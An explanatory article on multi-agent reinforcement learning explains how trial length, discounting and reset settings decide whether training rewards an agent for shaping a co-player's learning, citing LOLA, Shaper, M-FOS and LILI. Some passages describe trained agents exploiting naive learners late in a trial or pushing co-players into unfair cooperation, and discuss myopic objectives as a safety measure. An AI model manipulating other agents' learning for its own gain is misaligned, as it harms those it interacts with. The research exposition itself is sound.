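# Meta-Episode Length: When a Co-Player's Learning Becomes Part of the Objective

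## Training an agent against another agent that is learning

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, programs learn by trial and error alongside other programs, some of which may also be learning. Training adds up an agent's reward over a stretch of play before adjusting the agent. Researchers call this stretch a trial or a meta-episode, and whoever sets up the training chooses its length. That length determines whether training rewards an agent for changing how another agent learns. If another player, or co-player, updates its behavior partway through the meta-episode, anything the agent did to influence that update affects the total reward, and training can reinforce it. If the meta-episode ends before the co-player updates, the influence doesn't affect the total.

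### Policies, returns and gradients

A policy is a rule that turns what an agent observes into probabilities over its possible actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. After each action, the environment gives the agent a number called the reward. An episode is one play of the underlying game, which lasts T steps and then restarts from its initial state. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually discounted so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, for some γ between 0 and 1. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard objective as finding the policy with the highest expected discounted return within an episode.

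Policy gradient methods improve the policy on that objective gradually. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy, and an algorithm estimates which change to θ would raise the expected return, then moves θ slightly in that direction. The simplest estimator makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that came after it, minus a baseline that reduces noise. Only rewards inside the sum are counted, so moving the end of the sum changes which of an action's consequences training can reinforce.

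### The naive learner

With two agents, the expected return of agent 1 depends on both sets of parameters, so write it V₁(θ₁, θ₂). Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, the paper behind a method known as LOLA, define a naive learner as an agent that repeats the update

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₁

where δ is a step size. The derivative treats θ₂ as a constant. "Naive" describes that omission and nothing else; a naive learner can be a large network with a good memory. The definition has lasted. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, use the same rule for their naive co-players, with one exact gradient step after each episode.

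But θ₂ is not a constant. The co-player, if it is a naive learner as well, takes a step of its own:

Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂

so a policy that did well against θ₂ may do badly against θ₂ + Δθ₂. From where agent 1 stands, the environment keeps changing. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes it, one agent's evolving strategy alters what the best strategy is for everyone else. Standard algorithms assume an environment that holds still, and Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, give this mismatch as a reason why they often fail to find effective policies among other learners.

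The change is also partly agent 1's own doing, because θ₁ appears in the formula for Δθ₂. The co-player computes its step from episodes in which agent 1 took part. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, locate the channel in the co-player's observation history: agent 1's actions alter that history, and the co-player learns from it. For a small step, agent 1's return after the co-player's update is approximately

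V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂

A naive learner differentiates V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and ignores the added term, which contains the entire incentive to influence the co-player's next update. Weis and colleagues divide the existing remedies into two families. Methods like LOLA account for the missing influence by differentiating through a simulated co-player update. The other family keeps the same gradient rule but extends the sum of rewards to cover several real co-player updates.

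### Two small games

Much of the evidence comes from two games simple enough to analyze exactly. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Foerster and colleagues use the following payoffs, with the agent's listed first, and *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) uses the same ones.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
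| **Agent defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In the iterated version, the same two players play repeatedly and can react to earlier rounds. A common simplification is to let them remember only the last round. Five numbers then describe a policy completely: the probability of cooperating at the start, and the probability of cooperating after each of the last round's four possible outcomes.

Two naive learners usually end up defecting against each other. If a co-player cooperates with probability p regardless of history, cooperating against it earns an average of 2p − 3 per round and defecting earns 2p − 2, so defecting is always better by one point. Cooperating can be better only against a co-player whose later moves depend on one's own. The best-known policy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, and two tit-for-tat players earn −1 each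 per round. But a randomly initialized co-player seldom reciprocates this consistently, so each learner's gradient tends to point toward defection. Once both always defect, neither can do better by changing its policy alone, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, and learning settles there.

Across 50 training runs, Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of naive learners finished with an average of −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection. The figure was the same whether the learners used exact gradients or estimates from sampled play, so sampling noise does not explain the result. Network size does not explain it either, since large language models show the same pattern. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open-weight models against each other with a standard policy gradient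 method. They used a prisoner's dilemma, disguised by relabeling the moves A and B, and two games about dividing items. The models tended to cooperate at first, but in all three games their average rewards converged to the level that greedy play produces.

Papers use different payoffs, which matters when comparing their scores. Meulemans and colleagues add 2 to every entry in the payoff table, so mutual defection scores 0 instead of −2. Lee and colleagues use another scale, where mutual cooperation scores 3 and defecting against a cooperator scores 5.

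The other game is matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails. The agent wins if the two match, and the co-player wins if they differ.

| | Co-player: heads | Co-player: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Agent: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds. Naive learners do not find it. In Foerster and colleagues' runs, they moved toward nearly deterministic play, which the other player's next update could exploit, and their average reward varied widely between runs around a mean of zero. Matching pennies is a useful companion to the prisoner's dilemma because its payoffs always sum to zero, so an agent that profits from steering a co-player's learning does so entirely at the co-player's expense.

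### Joining episodes into a trial

Summing reward over several episodes comes from meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to be good at learning. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) drew an environment at random and let the agent play n episodes in it, a series they called a trial. Their policy was a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory, or hidden state, from step to step. The network received its past actions and rewards as input and kept its hidden state between episodes, resetting it only when a new trial began. Training maximized the total reward over each trial. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as learning at two speeds, with the weights changing slowly, once per trial, and the hidden state adapting quickly between those updates.

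In one of Duan and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to find a target in an unfamiliar maze, with a small penalty for every step. The layout stayed the same for the whole trial, so the best strategy was to search efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target in later ones. Summing reward over the whole trial gives the agent a reason to remember the layout after reaching the target, which a single-episode sum would not. On small random environments, the trained network beat every hand-designed algorithm in the comparison when trials had 10 episodes, but fell behind several of them when trials had 100. Duan and colleagues attributed this to longer trials being harder to learn from.

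Unlike a maze, a learning co-player changes its policy between episodes, partly because of what the agent did in them. Summing the agent's reward across episodes therefore rewards influencing the co-player as well as exploring. Lu and colleagues made this explicit in 2022 by treating each episode as a single move in a larger "meta-game" whose state consists of both players' policies. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) returned to a single recurrent network much like Duan's.

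1. The training program draws a co-player and sets the agent's hidden state to zero.
2. The two play an episode, during which neither changes its parameters.
3. The co-player updates its parameters by its own learning rule.
4. The game restarts against the updated co-player. The co-player's hidden state goes back to zero, while the agent's carries over.
5. After E episodes, the training program adds up the agent's E returns and updates the agent's parameters.

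The co-player updates its parameters E times in such a trial, but the last update comes too late to affect any reward in the sum, so only E − 1 updates count, and none do when E is 1. A co-player can also learn without changing its parameters. Weis and colleagues trained agents that adapt to an opponent within one 100-step episode through memory alone, and found that a new agent could learn to exploit that adaptation. Even a one-episode trial against such a co-player includes some of its learning.

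By design, the agent's parameters stay fixed while the co-player's change. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into an ordinary single-agent one, provided the co-player's learning rule stays the same. The co-player's policy changes from episode to episode, but the rule behind those changes is a stable feature of the environment that the agent can learn like any other.

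The terminology is not standardized. Meulemans and colleagues call one run of episodes a meta-trajectory and use "meta-episode" for a batch of such runs played in parallel, whereas Lu and colleagues use "meta-episode" for a single run. "Horizon" usually means the number of steps in an episode, but Beck and colleagues use "task-horizon" for a number of episodes. In *COLA* (2022), a variant of LOLA, the "look-ahead rate" is the learning rate that the method assumes for the opponent, not the number of updates it anticipates.

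| Term | Meaning | Equivalents in the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | One play of the game, T steps long | Inner episode (Lu and colleagues, Meulemans and colleagues); match (Lee and colleagues) |
| Trial | A run of E episodes over which training sums reward before changing the trained parameters | Meta-episode (Lu and colleagues); meta-trajectory (Meulemans and colleagues); lifetime (Beck and colleagues, Lee and colleagues) |
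| Trial length, E | Number of episodes in a trial | n (Duan and colleagues); task-horizon, H (Beck and colleagues); M (Meulemans and colleagues); T (Lu and colleagues) |
| Look-ahead | Number of future co-player updates that a gradient method simulates and differentiates through | Look-ahead steps (Meulemans and colleagues) |

### Shaping and myopia

Shaping means acting to change what a co-player learns because the change raises one's own later reward. An agent that only forecasts predicts a co-player's next update and prepares a good reply without trying to alter the update, and Foerster and colleagues use this difference to distinguish LOLA from earlier work. Shaping is also unrelated to "reward shaping", the older practice of adding extra rewards to make a task easier to learn. Shaping need not hurt the co-player. In Foerster and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner averaged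 −1.54 per round against a LOLA agent, worse than the LOLA agent's −1.28 but well above the −1.99 it averaged against another naive learner.

Whether training encourages shaping depends on how far into the future the objective counts rewards. *IID vs Myopia* (Abram Demski, 2019) represents this by specifying how much weight each decision n should give each reward i. At one extreme, each decision gives weight only to the reward that immediately follows it. In the episodic case, a decision gives full weight to rewards in its own episode and none to later ones. An objective is myopic in the sense used here if it gives no credit for effects beyond some boundary. For trial length, the relevant boundary is the co-player's next update.

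*Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) describes a button that gives a reward of +1 in the current episode and -10 in the next. If training sums reward over one episode at a time, pressing the button is the better action, but if it sums over two, pressing in the first lowers the total by 9. The agent, including its memory and intelligence, can be identical in both cases.

Demski distinguishes failing to remember the past from failing to look ahead, and notes that an agent can do either without the other. Wiping an agent's hidden state between episodes is therefore a different intervention from ending the sum of rewards there. An agent with a myopic objective can also still influence its co-player within an episode. For example, it might cooperate with a tit-for-tat player to keep that player cooperating. This affects the player's next move, not its learning, and a one-episode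 objective rewards it in full.

"Myopic" can also describe a method or the way an agent reasons. Lu and colleagues call LOLA myopic because it accounts for only a few of the opponent's updates, although an objective that counts even one update extends past the episode boundary. Xu and Hubinger focus mainly on myopic cognition and warn that myopic training may produce it but does not guarantee it. *MONA* (2025) deliberately restores far-sighted behavior. It trains an agent on immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of steps that look useful for later, so the agent can learn to act with the future in view although the optimization covers only the present step.

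## How trial length decides what is optimized

### The objective and its two parts

Write θ₂(e) for the co-player's parameters during episode e. Training on trials of E episodes looks for the parameters θ₁ that maximize

J(θ₁) = 𝔼 [ V₁(θ₁, θ₂(1)) + V₁(θ₁, θ₂(2)) + … + V₁(θ₁, θ₂(E)) ]

where 𝔼 is the average over starting co-players and over chance events in play. After each episode, the co-player's learning rule turns θ₂(e) into θ₂(e+1), using what happened in that episode. Lu and colleagues, Khan and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues all maximize a sum of this form, and Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, do the same with language models.

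A change in θ₁ affects J by two routes. If the co-player's updates are exact gradient steps, the gradient is

dJ/dθ₁ = 𝔼 [ Σₑ₌₁..E ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂(e))/∂θ₁ + Σₑ₌₂..E (dθ₂(e)/dθ₁) · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂(e))/∂θ₂ ]

The first sum is the direct effect on reward, with the co-player's parameters in each episode held constant. The second is the effect through the co-player's learning. It starts at e = 2 because the training program draws θ₂(1) before the agent has acted, so θ₁ cannot affect it. In general, the second sum has E − 1 terms, one for each counted update. At E = 1 it is empty, leaving the naive learner's gradient. The update after episode j can affect reward in all E − j episodes that follow. A 10-episode trial therefore has 9 counted updates but 45 pairings of an update with a later episode, so the incentive to influence the co-player can grow faster than the trial length.

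Meulemans and colleagues derive a matching split for agents that learn from sampled play. Their gradient credits each action with the reward that follows it in the same episode and the reward in all later episodes of the trial, with a correction for co-players that learn from batches of games. The later-episode part is exactly the shaping part if the agent's memory resets each episode, but it also includes credit for finding out how the co-player behaves if the agent keeps its memory.

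Lengthening a trial also changes the first sum, because the agent meets the co-player at several stages of its learning. A higher score on longer trials therefore doesn't prove shaping. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment that separates the two effects. After each stretch of play, the experimenters replaced the opponent with a slightly more trained version, which had been trained in games without the agent. The agent could prepare for the opponent's changes but could not cause them, so the second sum was zero however long the sequence ran.

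Kim and colleagues also show what goes wrong when the objective includes the co-player's learning but the gradient leaves it out. In their example, the agent picks a number x and the opponent picks a number y. The agent earns xy, the opponent earns −xy, and each takes one gradient step before the reward that counts. Suppose the step size is 0.5 and the opponent starts at y = 1. A gradient that ignores the opponent's response pushes x up to 2. The opponent's step then brings y down to 0, and the agent earns nothing, when it would have earned 0.5 by staying at x = 0. The full gradient settles at x = 0.75 and earns about 0.78. In their experiment, with random starting opponents, training without the term for the opponent's response also made the agent's results worse, while training with it converged to a winning strategy. Trial length therefore determines which effects count in the objective,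 but a training method can still fail to follow that objective.

The same structure appears in drug design. *ADIOS* (Towers, Kalisz and colleagues, 2025) optimizes simulated antibodies against a virus that mutates to escape them. Each antibody's score is its average payoff against the original virus and the next H variants, and H = 0 is the paper's "myopic" objective. H corresponds to E − 1, the number of adaptations whose consequences count. Averaging instead of summing rescales the score without changing which antibody is best for a given H.

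### A concession that pays off later

Suppose the agent makes a concession by cooperating in one round where it could have defected. With Foerster and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma payoffs, this costs 1 point. Suppose the co-player's next update then raises its probability of cooperating by 0.2 in one round of every later episode. The agent gains 2 points whenever the co-player cooperates instead of defecting, so the change is worth 0.4 points per later episode. A concession in the first episode has E − 1 later episodes in which to pay off, and its net value is

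−1 + 0.4(E − 1)

| Trial length, E | Counted updates | Net value of a first-episode concession | Outer discount needed for it to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.0 | Never pays |
| 3 | 2 | −0.2 | Never pays |
| 4 | 3 | +0.2 | Above 0.912 |
| 10 | 9 | +2.6 | Above 0.726 |
| Endless | No limit | No limit | Above 0.714 |

At E = 3 the objective includes two updates, but the concession still loses more than it gains. This does not prevent shaping in general, because a concession that gives up only 0.3 for the same benefit would produce a net gain at E = 2. Only E = 1 removes the incentive for every concession, however little it gives up.

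The example assumes that the co-player's new habit lasts, but a real naive learner keeps updating, and later updates may undo earlier ones. If 80% of the benefit survives each further update, the concession has a positive net value only from E = 5 onward, and that value never exceeds +1. If 60% or less survives, the net value is never positive, even in an endless trial. Longer trials strengthen the incentive to shape only to the extent that the effects of shaping persist.

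The last column of the table concerns a second lever, the outer discount. Call it β, and multiply the reward in each later episode by another factor of β. In an endless trial, the concession is worth

−1 + 0.4(β + β² + β³ + …) = −1 + 0.4β/(1 − β)

which is positive only if β exceeds 1/1.4, or about 0.714. A designer can therefore run very long trials and still make this concession unprofitable. As with E, though, a cheaper concession might still pay, and only β = 0 excludes them all.

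A discount β corresponds to a trial length of 1/(1 − β) episodes, the sum of the weights in an endless discounted trial. At the threshold discount, this is 3.5, which is also the length at which an undiscounted trial would break even. At a discount of 0.9, it is 10, and a first-episode concession has the same value, +2.6, as in an undiscounted trial of 10 episodes. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) uses this effective horizon to argue that discounted objectives are myopic even when play never ends.

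Designers can also set the outer discount by accident. If a per-step discount γ continues across episode boundaries, the outer discount is γ^T for episodes of T steps. With γ = 0.99, that is 0.90 for episodes of 10 steps but 0.37 for episodes of 100, which is too low for the concession to be worthwhile at any trial length. In the prisoner's dilemma, Meulemans and colleagues gave their naive learners a discount of 0.99 but used 1 for the agent they trained to shape those learners.

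In *Meta-Value Learning*, Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023) rely on the outer discount alone. Their method evaluates a pair of policies by the discounted sum of the returns the pair will earn as both players keep learning. They tested it on a game in which each player chooses one number and learning can settle at either of two outcomes, one of which both players prefer. Naive learners end up at whichever outcome is closer to their starting point. With their method, more starting points led to the preferred outcome as the discount rose, and above 0.9 all the points in the surveyed area did.

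Cooijmans and colleagues warn that this discount is hard to interpret because its meaning changes with the learning rate. If a co-player's steps are half as large, it needs roughly twice as many updates to change by the same amount, so a given β covers about half as much learning. E has the same problem, so two training runs that each count nine updates may let the agent influence very different amounts of the co-player's learning.

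### Near the end of a trial

A concession in episode e loses 1 immediately and gains 0.4 in each of the E − e later episodes, for a net return of −1 + 0.4(E − e). This is +0.2 with three later episodes, but −0.2, −0.6 or −1.0 with two, one or none. The best policy therefore makes no concessions in the last three episodes, whatever the length of the trial. At E = 10 it concedes in episodes 1 to 7, and at E = 4 only in the first. An outer discount makes it stop earlier; with β = 0.9 it makes no concessions in the last four episodes.

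To behave this way, the agent must be able to tell how much of the trial remains. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a game in which an agent earns 1 point for jumping but then loses 1 point on every remaining step. The best plan is to jump on the last step, but an agent that cannot tell the time does best by never jumping. When they gave a simulated hopping robot the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward and fall just before the cutoff, which gained it extra distance. If the time limit never changes, an agent with memory can get the same information by counting steps.

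In the concession example, an agent that cannot tell which episode it is in must concede at the same rate in all of them, including the late ones, where conceding is a net loss. If the effects of separate concessions add up, conceding in every episode is worth −E + 0.2E(E − 1), which is positive only when E is at least 7. At E = 4, a concession therefore improves the objective only for an agent that can distinguish the first episode from the rest. Adding up the effects is an idealization, because a co-player cannot cooperate more than 100% of the time.

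Meulemans and colleagues observed behavior that fits the end-of-trial effect. They trained agents against naive learners on trials of 20 episodes, each with 10 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Within a trial, the trained agents defected little at first and exploited the co-player toward the end. Agents they trained with Lu and colleagues' gradient rule defected from the start and earned less. The late exploitation may be a response to the approaching end, or the agents may wait until the co-player has learned to cooperate. Running the same agents on longer trials would help separate these explanations, because exploitation driven by the end should move later as the trial grows.

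The end-of-trial effect is milder than a well-known result about repeated games with a fixed end. *AI4GCC -- Track 3* (2023) gives the argument for the prisoner's dilemma. Both players defect in the last round because no later rounds remain for their choices to affect. Cooperating in the second-to-last round cannot change that, so both defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The argument requires both players to anticipate the end. A naive learner does not, so concessions in the early episodes are still worthwhile. If the co-player is also a trained agent that knows when the trial ends, the argument can apply again.

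An agent that knows when a game will end may not act on that knowledge. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), language models played ten-round cooperation games with the number of rounds stated in the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round 9 and never in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the final round. The models' parameters were not updated between rounds, so the results show how models respond to a known end, not what a particular trial length had taught them.

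### Random ends and average reward

One way to remove the effect is to end trials at random. Suppose that after every episode the trial continues with probability q. However many episodes have passed, the expected number still to come is q/(1 − q), so a concession is worth the same in every episode:

−1 + 0.4q/(1 − q)

This is the outer-discount formula with q in place of β. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) explain that a constant, known risk of ending affects the value of future reward in the same way as an exponential discount equal to the probability of continuing. A random end therefore removes the final stretch in which no concessions are made, but leaves the objective as myopic as a discount of q would. If the designer also applies an outer discount, it multiplies with q. Values of 0.9 and 0.75 would each make the concession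 worthwhile on their own, but their product, 0.675, does not.

At the same average length, ending trials at random strengthens the incentive to shape. If each episode has a q = 0.9 chance of being followed by another, a trial lasts 10 episodes on average, and a concession is worth +2.6 whenever it comes. In a fixed trial of 10, only a first-episode concession is worth that much. Randomizing the end doesn't help keep shaping out of the objective, since with any q above zero some of the co-player's updates count toward it.

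The probability of continuing also has to stay constant. If the designer draws the trial length uniformly from 1 to 10, the agent in episode e can expect (10 − e)/2 more episodes. The concession breaks even in episode 5 and has a negative expected return after that, so the agent stops conceding earlier than it would in a fixed trial of 10. If the continuation probability is hidden and varies from trial to trial, conceding instead becomes more valuable as the trial goes on. For example, if the probability is 0.5 in half of the trials and 0.9 in the rest, the first concession is worth +1.0 on average. A trial that reaches its fifth episode probably has the 0.9 probability, so a concession there is worth about +2.3.

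Experiments with people suggest that how a game ends may matter less in practice than in theory. In *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma*, Normann and Wallace (2011) compared known, unknown and random ends and found no significant difference in average cooperation, although the rule may have affected play near the end. Longer expected games did significantly increase cooperation. However, the participants had few chances to learn from experience, while an agent that trains over thousands of trials has many more chances to learn that late concessions bring no benefit.

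A more radical change is to maximize average reward over an endless interaction, as Kim and colleagues proposed in 2022. Their objective is the limit of total reward divided by total time, so reward in the distant future counts as much as reward now, and a temporary loss does not affect the average. A single concession that permanently raised reward by 0.4 per episode would be worthwhile whether the initial loss was 1 or 1,000. This is the least myopic of the objectives discussed here. Taken literally, it also ignores how long the co-player takes to reach the desired behavior, so their practical algorithm also gives some weight to reward along the way. If the benefit of each concession fades, a single one contributes nothing to the long-run average, and only a policy of conceding repeatedly can raise it.

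Pardo and colleagues train agents on short stretches of a task that has no natural end. At the cutoff, the training program adds an estimate of the reward that would have followed, which is called bootstrapping. Their hopping robot trained this way on episodes of 200 steps and learned to keep hopping for at least a million. Bootstrapping at the end of a trial removes the end effect by giving the agent credit for reward beyond the boundary. It can therefore undo a choice of E = 1. If the estimate at the end of the episode depends on how the co-player is about to change, the agent gets credit for influencing an update that the trial was supposed to exclude.

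### Count updates, not episodes

The count of E − 1 updates holds when the co-player updates after each episode. If it updates after every k episodes, and the trial begins just after an update, the number of counted updates is (E − 1)/k, rounded down. A trial of k or fewer episodes therefore has no counted updates. With k = 5, a trial needs six episodes to have one. The schedule also changes how long a trial must be for shaping to be worthwhile. With k = 5, a concession in any of the first five episodes brings no benefit until the sixth, so its net value is −1 + 0.4(E − 5), which is positive only when E is at least 8.

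The starting point matters because the co-player's schedule may carry on from one trial to the next. Suppose trials last three episodes and the co-player updates after every fifth episode. The second trial covers episodes 4 to 6, with an update after episode 5. The fourth covers episodes 10 to 12, with an update after episode 10. Two of every five trials contain a counted update, even though each trial is shorter than the interval between updates. To prevent this, the designer can restart the co-player's schedule with each trial or choose a trial length that divides k evenly.

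Updates are also easy to miscount when games run in parallel. Meulemans and colleagues' co-players in the prisoner's dilemma learn from 16 games played side by side and update once when all of them finish, so they update after every episode rather than every 16. Kim and colleagues' 2020 theorem assumes an update after every K games, and a designer using such a figure needs to know whether the K games run in sequence or at once. The final update can be miscounted too. Garcia Segura and colleagues use trials of five episodes and describe the agent as exposed to five opponent updates per trial, but the fifth comes after the last episode and can't affect play in that trial.

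Some co-players change during an episode. In Kim and colleagues' 2022 framework, every agent may update after each step, so a single episode of T steps can have T − 1 counted updates. Other co-players learn through memory alone, as in the experiments by Weis and colleagues, where a new agent learned to push such a co-player into cooperating on unfair terms. Learning agents trained together in a mixed population came to cooperate, but they defected against each other when told at the start whom they were facing, which removed the need to work this out during play. If a co-player adapts within an episode, setting E = 1 leaves its learning inside the objective. To exclude that learning, a designer has to stop summing rewards before the co-player adapts or prevent it from adapting.

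## What to reset between episodes and what to carry over

The count of E − 1 updates holds only if the training program adds up reward across episodes and the co-player keeps what it learned in one episode when the next begins. Each of these is a separate setting in the code, and so is the agent's memory. Khan and colleagues specify all three in the pseudocode for Shaper, their method for training a single recurrent network to shape naive learners.

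### Shaper's training loop

The loop follows the steps of a trial described earlier, from drawing a co-player to updating the agent on its summed reward. The table lists what the program does with each quantity at the start of a trial and between episodes. These operations all have their own lines in the pseudocode except the game's reset, which happens inside the call that plays the episode.

| | At the start of a trial | Between episodes |
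|---|---|---|
| **Game state** | Reset | Reset |
| **Co-player's memory** | Reset | Reset |
| **Co-player's parameters** | Drawn afresh | Updated, then carried over |
| **Agent's hidden state** | Reset | Carried over |
| **Summed return** | Reset | Carried over |
| **Agent's parameters** | Carried over from the last trial's update | Unchanged |

Unlike the pseudocode, the accompanying text describes the agent's parameters and hidden state as randomly initialized at the start of a trial. This can't be right for the parameters, since it would erase the previous trial's training. Random values would work as well as zeros for the hidden state, provided they contain no information about the previous co-player.

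In the prisoner's dilemma, Khan and colleagues used trials of 100 episodes with 100 rounds each, so 99 of the co-player's updates counted. Episode boundaries are harder to see in more complicated games. In their gridworld version of the prisoner's dilemma, players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, then fire a beam at each other to play a round with whatever mix they hold. After each encounter, both players freeze for five steps and reappear somewhere else, and the coins return. The co-player doesn't update at these restarts, although they look like new episodes, so counting them as episode boundaries would give too many updates.

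Information can also pass between games that run in parallel. The co-player learns from a whole batch of games, while the agent has a separate hidden state in each one, so a single hidden state may miss most of what drove the co-player's update. Khan and colleagues' remedy is to blend the hidden states at every step, replacing each hidden state h with

λ · (average of h over the batch) + (1 − λ) · h

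where λ sets how much the games share. In their tests on the two matrix games, blending made little difference to Shaper. It helped only M-FOS, the earlier method of Lu and colleagues, which learned the prisoner's dilemma faster with it. Khan and colleagues suggest that M-FOS gained because it remembers less of the trial, so the other games told it something new.

### History and context

Khan and colleagues call what an agent has seen in the current episode its history, and what it has seen in the whole trial so far its context. Tit-for-tat needs only history, since it responds to the other player's last move. Context lets an agent track how the co-player is learning. By comparing the co-player's play across several episodes, the agent can work out how quickly and in which direction the co-player is changing, and can adjust if the co-player's learning rate changes partway through.

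Shaper gets both from one hidden state that it never resets within a trial. M-FOS uses two recurrent networks. One plays the game and resets its hidden state after each episode. The other keeps its hidden state throughout the trial, and before each episode it gives the first network a vector that stays fixed during that episode. On the matrix games, M-FOS used 5,360 parameters and Shaper used 1,104.

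Wiping an agent's hidden state does not remove information that the agent can observe again. Khan and colleagues found this in CoinGame, where two players pick up colored coins and taking a coin of the other player's color makes that player lose 2 points. An agent with no memory did about as well as Shaper, scoring 5.4 per episode to Shaper's 4.6, because the board reveals recent moves. If both players and a coin are on the same square, both players almost certainly went for the same coin, which means that one of them defected. Similarly, if a game does not restart fully between episodes, an agent can get context from the board even after its memory is wiped.

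### Four combinations

Memory across episodes and reward summed across episodes are independent settings, and researchers have built agents with every combination of the two. A naive learner has neither. Meulemans and colleagues, for example, gave their naive co-players the same kind of recurrent network as the agents that shaped them, but let them see only the current episode and learn only from its reward. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) trained a robot that uses its last encounter to predict what another agent will do next. One version, LILI (No Influence), maximizes reward in the current encounter only. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) scored an agent on its total reward while its co-player learned, but gave it no memory of earlier episodes. Shaper remembers earlier episodes and maximizes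 total reward across them.

| | Reward cut off after each episode | Reward summed across episodes |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory of earlier episodes wiped or absent** | Ordinary naive learner | Good Shepherd |
| **Memory of earlier episodes kept** | LILI (No Influence) | Shaper |

Small edits to Shaper's loop move it to another cell. If the program zeroes the agent's hidden state before every episode, the agent loses its context but still gains from shaping. If the program instead zeroes the total reward and updates the agent after every episode, the agent can still follow the co-player's learning but gets no credit for changing it.

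A third edit, drawing a new co-player before every episode instead of every trial, would prevent shaping without changing either setting. The agent would still have its memory, and the program would still sum its reward, but however long the trial is, each co-player would be replaced before anything it learned could affect the agent.

### LILI with and without influence

After each encounter in LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), an encoder network compresses the robot's states, actions and rewards into a short vector, z, that predicts the other agent's next strategy. The encoder isn't told what the strategies are. A second network has to use z to reconstruct the next encounter's rewards and state changes, so z has to capture whatever the other agent is about to do differently. The robot's policy then takes z as an input. This vector serves the same purpose as the hidden state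 in Shaper.

Xie and colleagues gave both versions this machinery and changed only the objective. LILI (No Influence) maximizes the expected reward of the current encounter. The full LILI maximizes

R₁γ + R₂γ² + R₃γ³ + …

where Rᵢ is the reward from encounter i. The sum has no fixed end, so the discount γ takes the place of trial length.

The other agents in these experiments change their strategy by simple rules, not by gradient learning. In one simulation, the robot has to approach a hidden target on a circle. If it finishes an encounter inside the circle, the target moves 0.2 radians clockwise, and if it finishes outside, the target moves the same distance counterclockwise. The no-influence version learned to predict the target's position and went straight to it every time. The full version deliberately stopped slightly short of the target or slightly past it, which kept the target moving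 back and forth near the robot's starting point. It gave up some accuracy to have less distance to cover in later encounters, and it earned more reward overall.

The second comparison used two real robot arms playing air hockey. The learning robot blocked, and the other shot left, center or right, aiming each time away from where the blocker had just been. A block earned 1 point, or 2 if the shot came from the left. The blocker also received a small penalty based on its distance from the puck.

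| | LILI (No Influence) | LILI |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | Current encounter | Discounted sum over encounters |
| **Shots to the left** | About a third | 41% |
| **Average reward per encounter** | 1.0 ± 0.05 | 1.15 ± 0.05 |

The opponent never shot in the same direction twice in a row, so the blocker could have raised the share of left shots to at most 50%. The shift toward the left is better evidence of influence than the difference in reward. Raising the share of left shots from 33% to 41% adds at most 0.08 points per encounter in bonuses if both versions block equally well. The rest of the 0.15-point gain must have come from better blocking, smaller distance penalties or chance.

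In three other simulations, the two versions performed the same. In one, a lander had to reach a target that alternated between two places regardless of what the lander did, so it had nothing to influence. In the other two, a car had to pass a driver who would move into whichever lane the car had used last time. The car could influence the driver, but both lanes were equally good for the car. An agent with an incentive to shape its co-player can therefore behave the same as one without it, if the game gives it no useful way to do so.

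How much an agent needs to remember depends on how far back the other agent looks. Xie and colleagues made the hidden target move according to the majority of the last N encounters, and gave LILI's encoder the same N encounters. The average reward was −0.72 for N = 1 and −1.74 for N = 5. For N = 11 it was −4.49, not much better than the −5.16 of a standard algorithm with no model of the other agent. The encoder had all the relevant information, but longer patterns were harder to learn.

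Influencing people proved harder still. The no-influence version outperformed the standard algorithm against an expert human player, blocking 29 of 40 shots compared with 18. Xie and colleagues had also planned to test the full version on people, but it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle and failed when people shot less precisely than the robot. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) attributes LILI's difficulty with people to its assumption that every partner adapts by the same fixed rule. LILI's successor, RILI, infers from a series of past encounters which rule the current partner is following.

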